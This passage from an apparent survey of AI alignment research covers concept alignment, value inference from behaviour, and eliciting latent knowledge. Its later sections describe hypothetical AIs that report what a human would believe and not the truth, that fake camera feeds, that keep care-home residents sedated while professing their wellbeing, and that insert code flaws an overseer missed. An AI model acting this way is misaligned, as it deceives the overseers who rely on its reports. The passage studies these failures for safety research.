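In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration may have removed the evidence for global convergence. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because some layers spread their inputs over more dimensions than others. If researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold.

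Suppose a pair of small models has a best score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, which gives a calibrated score of 0.375. A pair of larger models has a best score of 0.6, but one of its layers has such a high chance level that the threshold is 0.5, so its calibrated score is 0.2. The larger models then look less alike than the small ones, even if the layers that scored 0.6 had a low chance level.

The test covered four families of language models. A trend of 1 means that CKA with vision models always rises as the language model gets larger, and −1 means that it always falls.

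| Family | Trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead calibrated at a layer chosen in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

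The evidence for and against the Platonic hypothesis is fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so their trends could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would survive if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the best score, but it reversed. Halfway through BLOOMZ, normalising the data differently turned strongly positive trends into strongly negative ones, both for CKA and for shared neighbours. They add that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters say which differences between representations to ignore.

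Shi and colleagues also argue that overlap falls in large collections at least partly because models are being compared at a finer scale. Koepke and colleagues interpret their result in much the same way. However, a finer scale doesn't necessarily lower the overlap. When Shi's team enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 9 percent to under 1 percent, but it hardly changed between language models that differed only in their random starting point.

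### What convergence would give a tester

Studies of convergence compare models with other models. If models do converge at every scale, a tester could study one model closely and expect to find its concepts in others, but people might not share those concepts.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models can't show what the models represent. In an example they borrow from Fodor, a state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog also occurs when that person sees a horse in poor light. Two models with such a state would match perfectly, whether it represented only dogs or both dogs and poorly lit horses. Landau and Keren suggest that to find out which, researchers have to examine how the rest of the system uses the state.

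The broad agreement that researchers have found so far would not be enough for the care home, where the tester needs to know whether the AI distinguishes contented residents from sedated ones. Both groups are calm, and vision and language models arrange things differently within broad categories like "calm". There is also some evidence that models process a problem similarly at first and then differently. In Usama and Chang's study, CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer began to form and 0.274 in the layers after that.

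If human concepts are also converging with those of the models, as Wentworth's hypothesis implies, the tester gains much more. Her features and the AI's would then be roughly the same, which is the hardest assumption to defend in Brown and colleagues' proof. The AI could still have different values, just as two chess players see the same pieces and threats while wanting opposite results. But a tester who shares the players' concepts can easily discover this by asking each which of two positions they would rather reach.

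## Do concepts have to be aligned before values can be?

If shared concepts make it easy to find disagreements about values, it seems sensible to align the concepts first. Rane and colleagues think this order is necessary. They give the example of an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who both talk about "motion". The Aristotelian wants to explain changes of quality and the Newtonian wants to explain projectiles, so they would have trouble agreeing on which questions physics should pursue. They also discuss the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian. They attribute the death to the car having no concept of someone crossing a road away from a crosswalk. If they are right, giving pedestrian safety more weight in the car's decisions wouldn't have helped.

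*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) also defends aligning concepts before values, on the practical grounds that people can compare or contest a value judgment only once they understand the description of the situation behind it. It adds that current training methods, such as learning from people's ratings, work well where people and the AI already tacitly share such descriptions. If that is right, their success is weak evidence that they would work where the descriptions differ.

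### Why Alice went to the worse café

Rane and colleagues formalised the argument using construals. A construal is the simplified picture of a task that someone acts on. People leave things out of it to save effort, so their behaviour can mislead observers about what they want. For example, someone standing in a bike lane probably hasn't noticed the lane, but an observer who assumes they have could conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

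Their main example is Alice, who wants a coffee. She would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food place where she has to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She doesn't know that some of them are unlocked and that she could cut through, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she prefers the fast-food place.

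The usual way to infer values from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning, makes this mistake. It looks for the reward function R that best explains a path, assuming that the person planned it with a correct map T of where each action leads. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward function together with the map the person actually used, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

Suppose an observer watches Alice in three neighbourhoods. In the first, she can reach the bakery by the street, and she goes there. In the other two, the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food place. Suppose that 90 percent of the time, she picks her favourite among the cafés she thinks she can reach, and that the observer starts by thinking all four explanations are equally likely.

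| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Chance of her three choices | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |
| Fast food | yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 7% |
| Bakery | no | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 83% |
| Fast food | no | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 | 9% |

An observer who considers only the first two rows will be 90 percent sure that Alice prefers fast food, while one who considers all four will be 83 percent sure that she prefers the bakery.

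Rane and colleagues simulated this using mazes where some walls had light-coloured notches that a walker could pass through. For a walker in Alice's position, the method that inferred only rewards inferred the wrong preference with high confidence. The joint method inferred her preference correctly, even though she reached her favourite goal in only one maze out of three.

They also give a limit on how much it can cost to ignore construals. Imagine two machines that infer Alice's values and then act on them, one allowing for her construal and one assuming that she has the correct map. The difference in the reward they earn is at most

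γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (the largest mismatch between T and T̃).

Here γ is the factor by which each step into the future shrinks a reward, and R_max is the largest reward. The mismatch is the sum of the differences between where an action leads and where the person thinks it leads, and ranges from 0 to 2. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 90 times the mismatch. No policy can collect more than 10 in total, so the limit is uninformative once the mismatch exceeds about 0.11. For a door that Alice wrongly believes is locked, the mismatch is 2 and the limit is 180. The formula therefore permits a very large loss but doesn't show that one will occur. The evidence for an actual loss comes from the mazes.

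### Four walkers and a hundred observers

Rane and colleagues tested whether people reason about construals by showing 100 participants replays of four walkers. The participants judged whether each walker knew about the notches and whether the walker preferred the pink goal to the yellow one.

| Walker | Participants who got the preference right |
|---|---|
| Knows about notches, prefers pink | 99% |
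| Knows about notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't know, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't know, prefers pink (Alice's case) | 70% |

The participants' judgments had a correlation of 0.970 with those of the joint method and 0.757 with those of the method that inferred only rewards. These correlations rest on four scenarios and show little more than that the joint method was right about all four walkers and the other method was right about three. A method that was certain and right about all four would also have a correlation of 0.970 with the participants' answers, and one that was certain but wrong only about Alice would have a correlation of 0.757.

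The researchers also told participants in the instructions that each person would choose their preferred goal if they thought it was accessible, and that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who wasn't paying attention to the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can use construals when someone has explained them, and even then 30 percent got Alice's case wrong. The researchers gave the joint method the same help by writing both construals into it. They acknowledge that a short hard-coded list would not be enough in the real world, where a person might overlook countless features.

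It is also unclear whether Alice has a different concept. She knows what an unlocked building is and is only missing a fact about these buildings. Most of the paper's other examples are similar, such as the surgeon who doesn't realise that a tool is still inside the patient. These examples support the claim that we have to know what people believe to infer their values, which is close to what Lang and Forré argued about the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball.

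Even if we count Alice's ignorance as a difference in concepts, "prerequisite" seems too strong for this result. The joint method infers Alice's construal and her values together from the same walks, rather than settling her construal first. The machine also keeps its own correct map of the town and only has to work out what hers looks like. So a tester may not need to share an AI's concepts, as long as she can find out what they are.

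### When a person reads the machine

In the study, a machine infers a person's values, and the machine has the better map. When a person tests a machine's values, either of them might have the better map.

The argument carries over easily to cases where the AI is the one that misses something. Suppose a care-home robot keeps leaving one resident's tea in the corridor. It looks indifferent to him, but perhaps his door sticks and the robot treats it as locked. A tester who thinks of this can prop the door open and try again. Being able to set up such a case is an advantage. If the observer had never watched Alice in the neighbourhood where the street leads to the bakery, the same calculation would give only a 36 percent chance that she prefers the bakery.

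Verifying an AI's values is much harder if the AI makes distinctions that the tester doesn't. The joint method can only choose among the construals the tester lists, and she can't list one that depends on a concept she lacks. If she believes that every building is locked and the AI walks through one, she will notice that something is wrong. But if it takes a longer street because of something about the shorter one that she can't detect, she may conclude that it likes long walks. She might then be very confident in one of the explanations on her list even though all of them are wrong.

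The tester can't solve this by allowing every possible construal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any goal fits any behaviour if the observer can assume anything about how the agent plans, and a construal is part of how an agent plans. If Alice might be mistaken about any door in town, her walks are compatible with almost any preference. The tester has to allow enough construals to include the one Alice actually has, but few enough that her walks still rule out some preferences, and the tester doesn't know how many construals that first condition requires.

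Rane and colleagues agree that the standard of proof should be higher for a machine than for another person, because a machine lacks our bodies and experiences. They suggest taking the standard from research on children. For example, if researchers found that children can recognise an apple by 18 months, know how it feels to hold and bite one by three years, and use the word reliably by five, they could test a machine for the same abilities. This would be better than relying on a definition, but like other tests designed for people, it could miss mistakes that only a machine makes.

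### Do closer representations help?

Concept alignment would also be worth pursuing if it made values easier to teach. One early result suggests that getting part of the way there can be worse than not trying. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagined a teacher who describes a new object only by comparisons, such as "it is more like a horse than a boat". A student who sees different similarities will misunderstand some of these. If ε is the share of comparisons on which the two disagree, the number the student needs is proportional to at least

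1 / (1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)).

| Teacher and student agree on | Comparisons needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 |
| 75% | 5.3 |
| 60% | 34 |
| 50% | no number is enough |
| 10% | 1.9 |

A student that disagrees with its teacher on 90 percent of comparisons can learn as fast as one that agrees on 90 percent, because it can reverse each comparison it receives. If the student and teacher agree on only half, the comparisons give the student no information.

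Sucholutsky and Griffiths then compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The models most similar to people were the best at learning new categories from a few examples, but the least similar ones did better than those in the middle. The same pattern held for ordinary photographs that fool most classifiers. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned models labelled 60 percent of these photographs correctly, the five least aligned 31 percent, and the five closest to average alignment 10 percent.

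The theory may not explain this pattern. It puts the worst point at 50 percent agreement, but the analysis measured each model's distance from the average model, not from that point. The BEiT models all had very low alignment and learned well, so the success of the least aligned models may partly reflect the BEiT design. The effect was also weaker for pictures less like those used to measure alignment, and weakest for handwritten digits. Still, the study found models that learn well even though they represent similarities quite differently from people. These models should worry a tester most because their answers look fine.

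In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) gave an agent 50 written descriptions of actions that people had rated for morality. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose one of ten actions and received a score based on people's ratings. It could learn the scores, but its table of how similar the actions were to each other came from a language model and stayed fixed. Agents with more human-like tables learned faster, chose fewer harmful actions while learning, and did better on actions they hadn't tried. The same was true for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness.

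A small case shows why the table matters. Suppose the agent knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions whose similarity to each other is p, and both have similarity c to a new action. With similarities scaled so that an action's similarity to itself is 1, the agent predicts that the new action will score

c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p).

Suppose stealing candy and stealing an apple each score −2 and have a similarity of 0.5. A person who gives stealing a wallet a similarity of 0.7 to each would predict a score of −1.9 for it. An agent that puts this similarity at 0.2 would predict −0.5 and be much more willing to steal the wallet. If the agent agreed on 0.7 but made an equally large error about the similarity between stealing candy and stealing an apple, taking it to be 0, it would predict −2.8, which is closer to the person's prediction. Wynn and colleagues show more generally that errors about how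 new actions resemble familiar ones do more damage than errors about how familiar ones resemble each other.

This may be partly circular. People probably find stealing candy and stealing a wallet similar partly because both are wrong. If so, an agent that judges similarity as they do already has some of their values, so it isn't surprising that it learns the rest quickly. Wynn and colleagues describe representational alignment as helpful but not sufficient.

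Some later work tries to learn concepts and values together. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a list of labels for the values that matter in a domain, then aims to learn from behaviour what each label covers and how much each agent cares about it. In a care home, the method might learn what counts as "comfort" for the residents and how much independence they would give up for it. But people have to supply the labels, so the method can't discover a value that isn't on the list.

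### How a robot notices a missing feature

Some robots can detect that their features are inadequate. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot arm that carries coffee across a table while a person pushes it whenever they dislike its path. The robot assumes that people don't push harder than they need to. It therefore calculates the smallest push u\* that would have changed its features by the same amount as the real push u, and its confidence that it understands the push is

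k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k and λ are constants. If the real push has a strength of 5 and the smallest sufficient one has a strength of 4.9, the difference between the squares is about 1. If the push doesn't change any of the robot's features, u\* is zero and the difference is 25, so the robot is about 25 times less confident.

Earlier robots responded to low confidence by asking the person to teach them a new feature. Lourenço and colleagues point out that the robot may already have the right feature but have tied it to the wrong thing. In their simulation, a robot has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop, and then someone moves the laptop. When the person pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position, neither of the robot's two features changes. The robot then calculates what the features would have been if the laptop had stayed where it was. Its own path would have had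 a laptop cost of 20.1, and the corrected path 18.6. The lower cost explains the push, so the robot attaches the feature to the laptop wherever it goes. If nothing had explained the push, the robot would have asked for demonstrations.

The test used one simulated arm, two objects and two features, and the method assumes that people correct one feature at a time. Lourenço and colleagues leave open how the robot could tell a missing feature from a mistaken idea of how people push.

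A tester could also try the reverse and look for choices by the AI that her own features can't explain. A simple way is to offer it two options that are equal on every feature she can think of. If it consistently prefers one, it may just favour whichever comes first, which she can check by swapping the order. Otherwise, it must be using a feature she left out. But this only works if that feature differs between the two options, which could not happen in the care home as long as every resident reported accurately.

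### Learning what matters from feedback

A person may not be able to name the feature that a robot is missing. Someone who wants a bag of chips to arrive intact may only notice that they dislike how the robot squeezes it in the middle. In *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the person ranks videos, three at a time, instead of naming the feature. The method adjusts the robot's representation of images until videos the person likes about equally are close together. The robot then gets a higher reward the more closely its behaviour resembles a video the person liked.

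*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to push objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. With 150 rankings from a simulated person, the arm succeeded about 70 percent of the time using the new method, and at most about 10 percent of the time using a reward model trained directly on the same rankings. That reward model depended on irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the arm itself and the background. With only 25 rankings, the new method still succeeded about 45 percent of the time.

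On real robots, the team generated a much larger set of artificial rankings from 20 human ones, which cut the human feedback needed to a fifth. This helps when 200 rankings take a day to collect, but any misunderstanding in the first 20 also gets copied many times. Smart and colleagues worry more generally that replacing people with synthetic data and AI judges could close off other ways for people to contest a system's values.

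This is a good way to teach a robot, but the robot does not learn a person's concepts separately from their values. Two videos count as similar if the person likes them equally, so a distinction the person doesn't care about in this task may disappear from the representation. If the person later cares about it, the robot may have to learn it again. The robot can also confuse features that always occur together in the videos, as the feeding robot did when it moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

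### Talking it over

People usually repair differences in their concepts by talking. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, start from the example of a client who asks a designer to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The designer adds cartoons and bright colours, but the client wanted less text and bolder shapes. If the client replies "make it less childish", the designer has to guess what was wrong and may change things the client liked.

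In their framework, the AI displays its current interpretation of the concept, such as a list of attributes with preferred values, constraints and priorities. The person can then correct the interpretation instead of the poster. They might add an attribute, rule one out, give an example, or ask the AI to imagine a child looking at the poster from across a hallway. Subramonyam and colleagues apply this to a real quiz-writing tool that had trouble choosing what to focus on in a textbook. The tool could have shown the teacher that it was judging importance by, say, how often and where a term appeared. The teacher could then have removed those attributes and given more weight to causes.

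The tool never did this, and nobody has yet tested whether such conversations work better than ordinary prompting. Subramonyam and colleagues based their examples on problems reported with existing systems, and they acknowledge that a difference in concepts may not have caused those problems.

How much the two sides need to talk probably depends on how much experience they share. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a few examples can teach someone who has never seen an avocado what one is, because they already know a lot about fruit. Explaining a horse to people who have no horses takes much longer. Hu's mathematical theory treats an explanation as a seed from which the listener reconstructs the concept using their own experience. A language model has read a great deal about fruit and horses, so a few words may be enough for many human concepts. An AI might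 need many more words to explain a pattern it found in data no person has looked at.

For a tester, the main weakness is that the AI's displayed interpretation may not drive its choices. Subramonyam and colleagues say it isn't meant as a faithful readout of the model's internal state. In the care home, the AI could list "contented" and "active" under "well", accept every correction, and still choose plans that keep the residents sedated. The tester would have to check its choices against the interpretation they had agreed on. The conversation would still have helped her, since it might be the first time she had thought to distinguish calm residents from contented ones.

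### How much has to match?

Concepts may not have to be fully aligned. Subramonyam and colleagues require only that the remaining differences not matter for the task. Two collaborators can work well together even if they have very different associations with a poster, but a small disagreement about a safety requirement could ruin their work.

Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, gives this idea a precise form. A representation is adequate if an agent that uses it can do as well as one that sees everything. This is true when the situations it lumps together always share a best action. A forager who puts chanterelles and penny buns in a single group loses nothing, since she should keep both. If she groups chanterelles with jack-o'-lanterns, she has to treat all of them the same way. When a share p of the group is poisonous and all mistakes are equally bad, her best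 rule is wrong about the smaller of p and 1 − p. In the first wood, p is zero and colour is an adequate guide. If a quarter of the orange mushrooms in the next wood are jack-o'-lanterns, she will be wrong about a quarter of them. (Since poisoning a guest is far worse than wasting a chanterelle, she should really throw out everything orange.)

This fits what a tester needs, because she and the AI only have to agree on the features that affect the choice. But Huang stresses that adequacy depends on the task and the environment, so the tester has to know where the AI will work before she can tell which features matter. Huang also studies how an agent could find out whether its representation is adequate when it has a list of environments it might be in. If two of these look the same whatever the agent does, and its representation is adequate in only one of them, testing can't show whether the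 representation is adequate. The tester also may not have a complete list of environments.

Trying to align every concept also has a drawback, because human concepts are not always the best ones. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention protein folding and drug design as areas where a model should match the laws of physics or mathematics rather than the way people see things. Rane and colleagues, who want AI systems to make fewer strange mistakes, accept that strangeness can be valuable for discovery. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players with the help of a move he said no human would have made.

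In the care home, an AI might notice a pattern that the staff have no word for in how residents move shortly before they fall. Training it to use only the staff's concepts would make it easier to test, but more residents might fall. It would be better for the staff to learn the pattern from the AI, and then the tester could ask about it.

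## Can an AI be trained to answer in the tester's terms?

The care-home staff can learn the AI's pattern only if the AI describes it honestly, in words they understand. If people could rely on the AI to do that, the tester could also ask it whether the residents are well, instead of inferring things from its choices. But it is hard to train an AI to answer honestly when nobody can check the answer. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

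### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the current picture from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would like. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it, the video looks as good as if the diamond were safe.

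To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator infers the diamond's location from the predictor's state and reports it in human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

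| What happened | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| A clumsy thief took it | empty pedestal | "no" | "no" |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | diamond | "no" | "yes" |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters always get them right. The reporters differ only on the third case, which people would label wrongly. More training cases like the first two would not help, just as more residents who reported accurately did not help in the care home.

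Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people always mistake a good glass copy for the diamond, and 1 percent of the training cases contain one. The human simulator then matches every label while the direct translator matches 99 percent, so training favours the simulator.

### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game on paper. One player proposes a training method, and the other tries to describe a possible AI on which it would fail. A single plausible failure is enough to reject the method, even if it would work on most AIs. They chose this strict standard because they feared that methods that work on current systems could fail, with little warning, on much more capable ones.

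Some proposals would improve the labels. In one, a person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. If there are a hundred software flaws to exploit, she knows which one she used, so she can correctly label a theft that the observers miss. But a reporter could match her labels by simulating a more careful observer who checks for all hundred flaws. That reporter would still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody knows.

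AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but training a large model could be a much more efficient way to discover things than any process people can follow. People could also try to adopt the AI's model of the world, but that model might predict videos extremely well without containing anything they recognised as a diamond. They then could not use it to label the diamond's location.

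Other proposals would use training penalties to favour the translator over the human simulator. A penalty on complexity could do this when the predictor is small, because the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator has to become more complicated as the predictor's model grows, while the simulator doesn't, so with a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator. A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues found ways this could fail but could not rule out that it would work with cleverly chosen training cases.

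People could also compare a reporter's answers across cases. If it reports tampering when the tampering is obvious, but not in a nearly identical case where the tampering is hidden, it is probably simulating a human. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers change with what is really happening. A human simulator would earn less of this reward because it must give the same answers in two worlds that look identical on camera, even if the diamond is safe in only one. But a reporter might also earn the reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant hidden fact.

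### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the AI considers most probable. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time is honest when he repeats their call, even when they are wrong. The paper proves that, in suitable environments, a capable enough AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty.

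An evaluator can reward only what they believe to be true. If the evaluator judges sedated residents to be well 90 percent of the time, then answering "well" about a sedated resident earns a reward 90 percent of the time, and the honest answer earns one 10 percent of the time. Friedl and colleagues proved that if an evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible in training is dishonest. Random mistakes do less damage, because honest answers still earn the most reward even if the evaluator marks one answer in ten wrongly at random.

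Their main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares two goals:

- give the answer that is most likely to be true;
- give the answer that the evaluator would give.

In training the evaluator is always right, so both goals lead to the same answers, and an AI with either goal gets full marks. Outside training, where the evaluator makes mistakes, the answers differ. A training method that selects AIs only by how well they behave in training may therefore produce either one, so it can't guarantee an honest AI even if all the feedback is correct.

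The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, as it does in Santos-Grueiro's theorem about testing. The theorem also doesn't show that a dishonest AI is likely. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. So the theorem wouldn't apply if developers discovered that training reliably favours direct translators. It also might not apply if they used the AI's internal states as well as its answers, the approach in the similarly titled *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023).

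Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI model the world with the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. Even under these assumptions, the problem remains, because an AI could have exactly the tester's concept of "well" and still answer with whatever she would believe.

Another problem arises if the AI's model contains nothing that corresponds to "well", because it is then unclear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues leave this question open. In this case the tester is worse off than Quine's linguist, who could at least assume that he and the speaker were both looking at a rabbit.

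### Values about things nobody sees

Asking only about things that both the AI and its tester can observe might avoid the problem, but it would leave out most of what people care about. Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values depend on hidden variables in people's models of the world. He imagines an AI that shows him pictures of two possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country he rarely hears about. He would much prefer the other world, but he would probably rank them about the same because he wouldn't notice the difference in the pictures.

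An AI that learned only from such rankings would pursue people's estimates of what they value. According to *the pointers problem distilled*, it would in effect treat suffering as acceptable as long as people couldn't see it.

Waiting to see how things turn out doesn't always help. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system might never know if an engineer left it off. Some hidden variables also may not correspond to anything real. If a resident wants her late husband's ghost to be at peace, an AI whose model has no ghosts has nothing to connect her wish to.

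Language models have learned from vast amounts of text what people mean by their words, which probably helps a great deal with words like "diamond". But the vault's human simulator might understand the word perfectly and would still give the wrong answer. An AI may also use a familiar word for something slightly different. For example, its concept of a fusion power station might cover only the most efficient way to fuse atoms, while an engineer's concept includes the safety rules.

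### Carrying a goal into a new model

Suppose both models are written out in full. One could then look for a systematic way to carry a goal from one to the other, and de Blanc proposed such a method in 2011. An agent has scores for the states of its old model and has just adopted a new one. For each new state s, the method finds the probability φ(t | s) that it corresponds to each old state t, and then calculates

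new score of s = Σ φ(t | s) × old score of t,

where the sum runs over the old states.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps between the old and new models, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as using the new model directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. A program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch, measured by the KL divergence between the predictions.

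De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The program's best result matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second cell with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and split the new middle cell about equally between those two old cells.

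| Goal in the old corridor | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the second cell | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is de Blanc's example, and the result is what most people would expect. The second row applies the same map to another goal, and the agent gets half a point for standing in the middle cell. It's hard to say whether that is right, because the original goal didn't cover a corridor with a middle cell.

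De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the sensors and actions stay the same, which is reasonable for one agent revising its own model but not for a person and an AI. The method will produce the best map it can even when no good one exists, though a large remaining mismatch would be a warning.

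A goal stated only in terms of sensor readings would not need translating. De Blanc rejects such goals because people care about the world outside the sensors, and an agent with such a goal may try to manipulate the readings, as a vault would by faking its own camera picture.

### What feedback leaves open

Lang and Forré start from the person's side. They describe a person's ontology as a function λ that turns any course of events ξ into a list of feature strengths, and assume that the person values ξ at

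w · λ(ξ),

where w is the list of weights the person gives to the features. The person sees only some observation o and forms a belief ε(o) about the feature strengths, so their feedback is w · ε(o).

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, the aim is to write stories that a particular child will like. Four features matter, and the child rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
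|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The ratings of stories 2 and 4 together imply that non-linear telling has a weight of 2 and moral lessons a weight of −1. The rating of story 3 then implies that scariness has a weight of 1, and the rating of story 1 that rule-breaking has a weight of −2. These four ratings are enough to predict the child's opinion of any story that these features describe.

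Without story 3, the weight on scariness could be anything. In general, feedback can't rule out a change u to the weights if u · ε(o) is zero for every observation o, because such a change leaves the feedback the same. The remaining ambiguity is the set of changes u · λ(ξ) that these u make to the values of outcomes ξ. Other knowledge can sometimes remove this ambiguity. For example, if we know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons by the same amount, the weight on scariness must be 1 even without story 3.

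A person's mistaken belief doesn't always make their feedback ambiguous about what they value. Suppose someone reviews samples of computer code and misses the only security flaw in them. Their feedback doesn't show whether they dislike security flaws, like them or don't care, so an AI that learned from it might add flaws on purpose. If they also review one sample in which they notice a flaw, the ambiguity disappears. The sample they misjudged does no harm, as long as whoever interprets the feedback knows what they believed about it.

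### Translating between two lists of features

Since nobody has the person's own list of features, Lang and Forré ask when another list could replace it, such as one taken from inside an AI. They define a linear ontology translation as a matrix Ψ that turns the other list into the person's for every possible course of events:

Ψ λ_AI(ξ) = λ_person(ξ).

For example, the care-home AI might count four groups of residents, while the tester has only two features.

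| Group the AI counts | Adds to the tester's "well" | Adds to "reports being well" |
|---|---|---|
| Well and says so | 1 | 1 |
| Well but doesn't say so | 1 | 0 |
| Ill but claims to be well | 0 | 1 |
| Ill and doesn't claim to be well | 0 | 0 |

Each of the tester's features is the sum of the counts for certain groups, so a linear translation exists. No linear translation would exist if she cared only about whether anyone was ill, because no weighted sum of the counts gives that.

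Lang and Forré also require the translation, Ψ, to fit the tester's beliefs. If the AI's features describe what the tester thinks is happening, Ψ must turn that description into her own description. When both conditions hold, the AI's features can express everything she values and all the feedback she would give.

That still doesn't remove the ambiguity unless the feedback is also varied enough to settle the values of all outcomes as described with the AI's list. A longer list is more likely to have a translation into the tester's features, but it also tends to leave more ambiguity. If outcomes can vary independently in a million features, and nothing else is known about her values, she would have to give feedback on at least a million cases.

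Restricting the values a person could have can help resolve this ambiguity. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a person watches a robot hand press a button and sees the scene only from below. The scene and its mirror image look the same from there, so a model that treats them as different allows the possibility that the person likes one and dislikes the other. Adding the assumption that the person values mirror images equally removes the ambiguity.

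With a translation Ψ, a tester could convert her weights w into the matching weights on the AI's features, Ψᵀw. For example, a tester who cares only about how many residents are well would give weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0 to the four groups. She could then write preference queries in the AI's terms, and the assumption of shared features in Brown and colleagues' proof would no longer be a problem. But somebody would first have to find both the AI's features and Ψ. Lang and Forré propose that future experiments try sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal states down into features.

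### When a translation must exist

De Blanc's method searches for a match, and Lang and Forré's theorem assumes one. Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which there has to be one in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe, but may explain their observations with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is a natural latent of two observations if

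- the observations are independent of each other once its value is known;
- either observation alone is enough to determine its value.

Suppose lonely residents skip 70 percent of their meals and other residents skip 30 percent, and the meals are otherwise unrelated. A single missed breakfast is weak evidence of loneliness. But someone who sees either 90 breakfasts or 90 suppers, and guesses that a resident is lonely if they skip at least half, will be wrong less than once in 10,000 guesses. Loneliness is therefore very nearly a natural latent of the breakfasts and the suppers.

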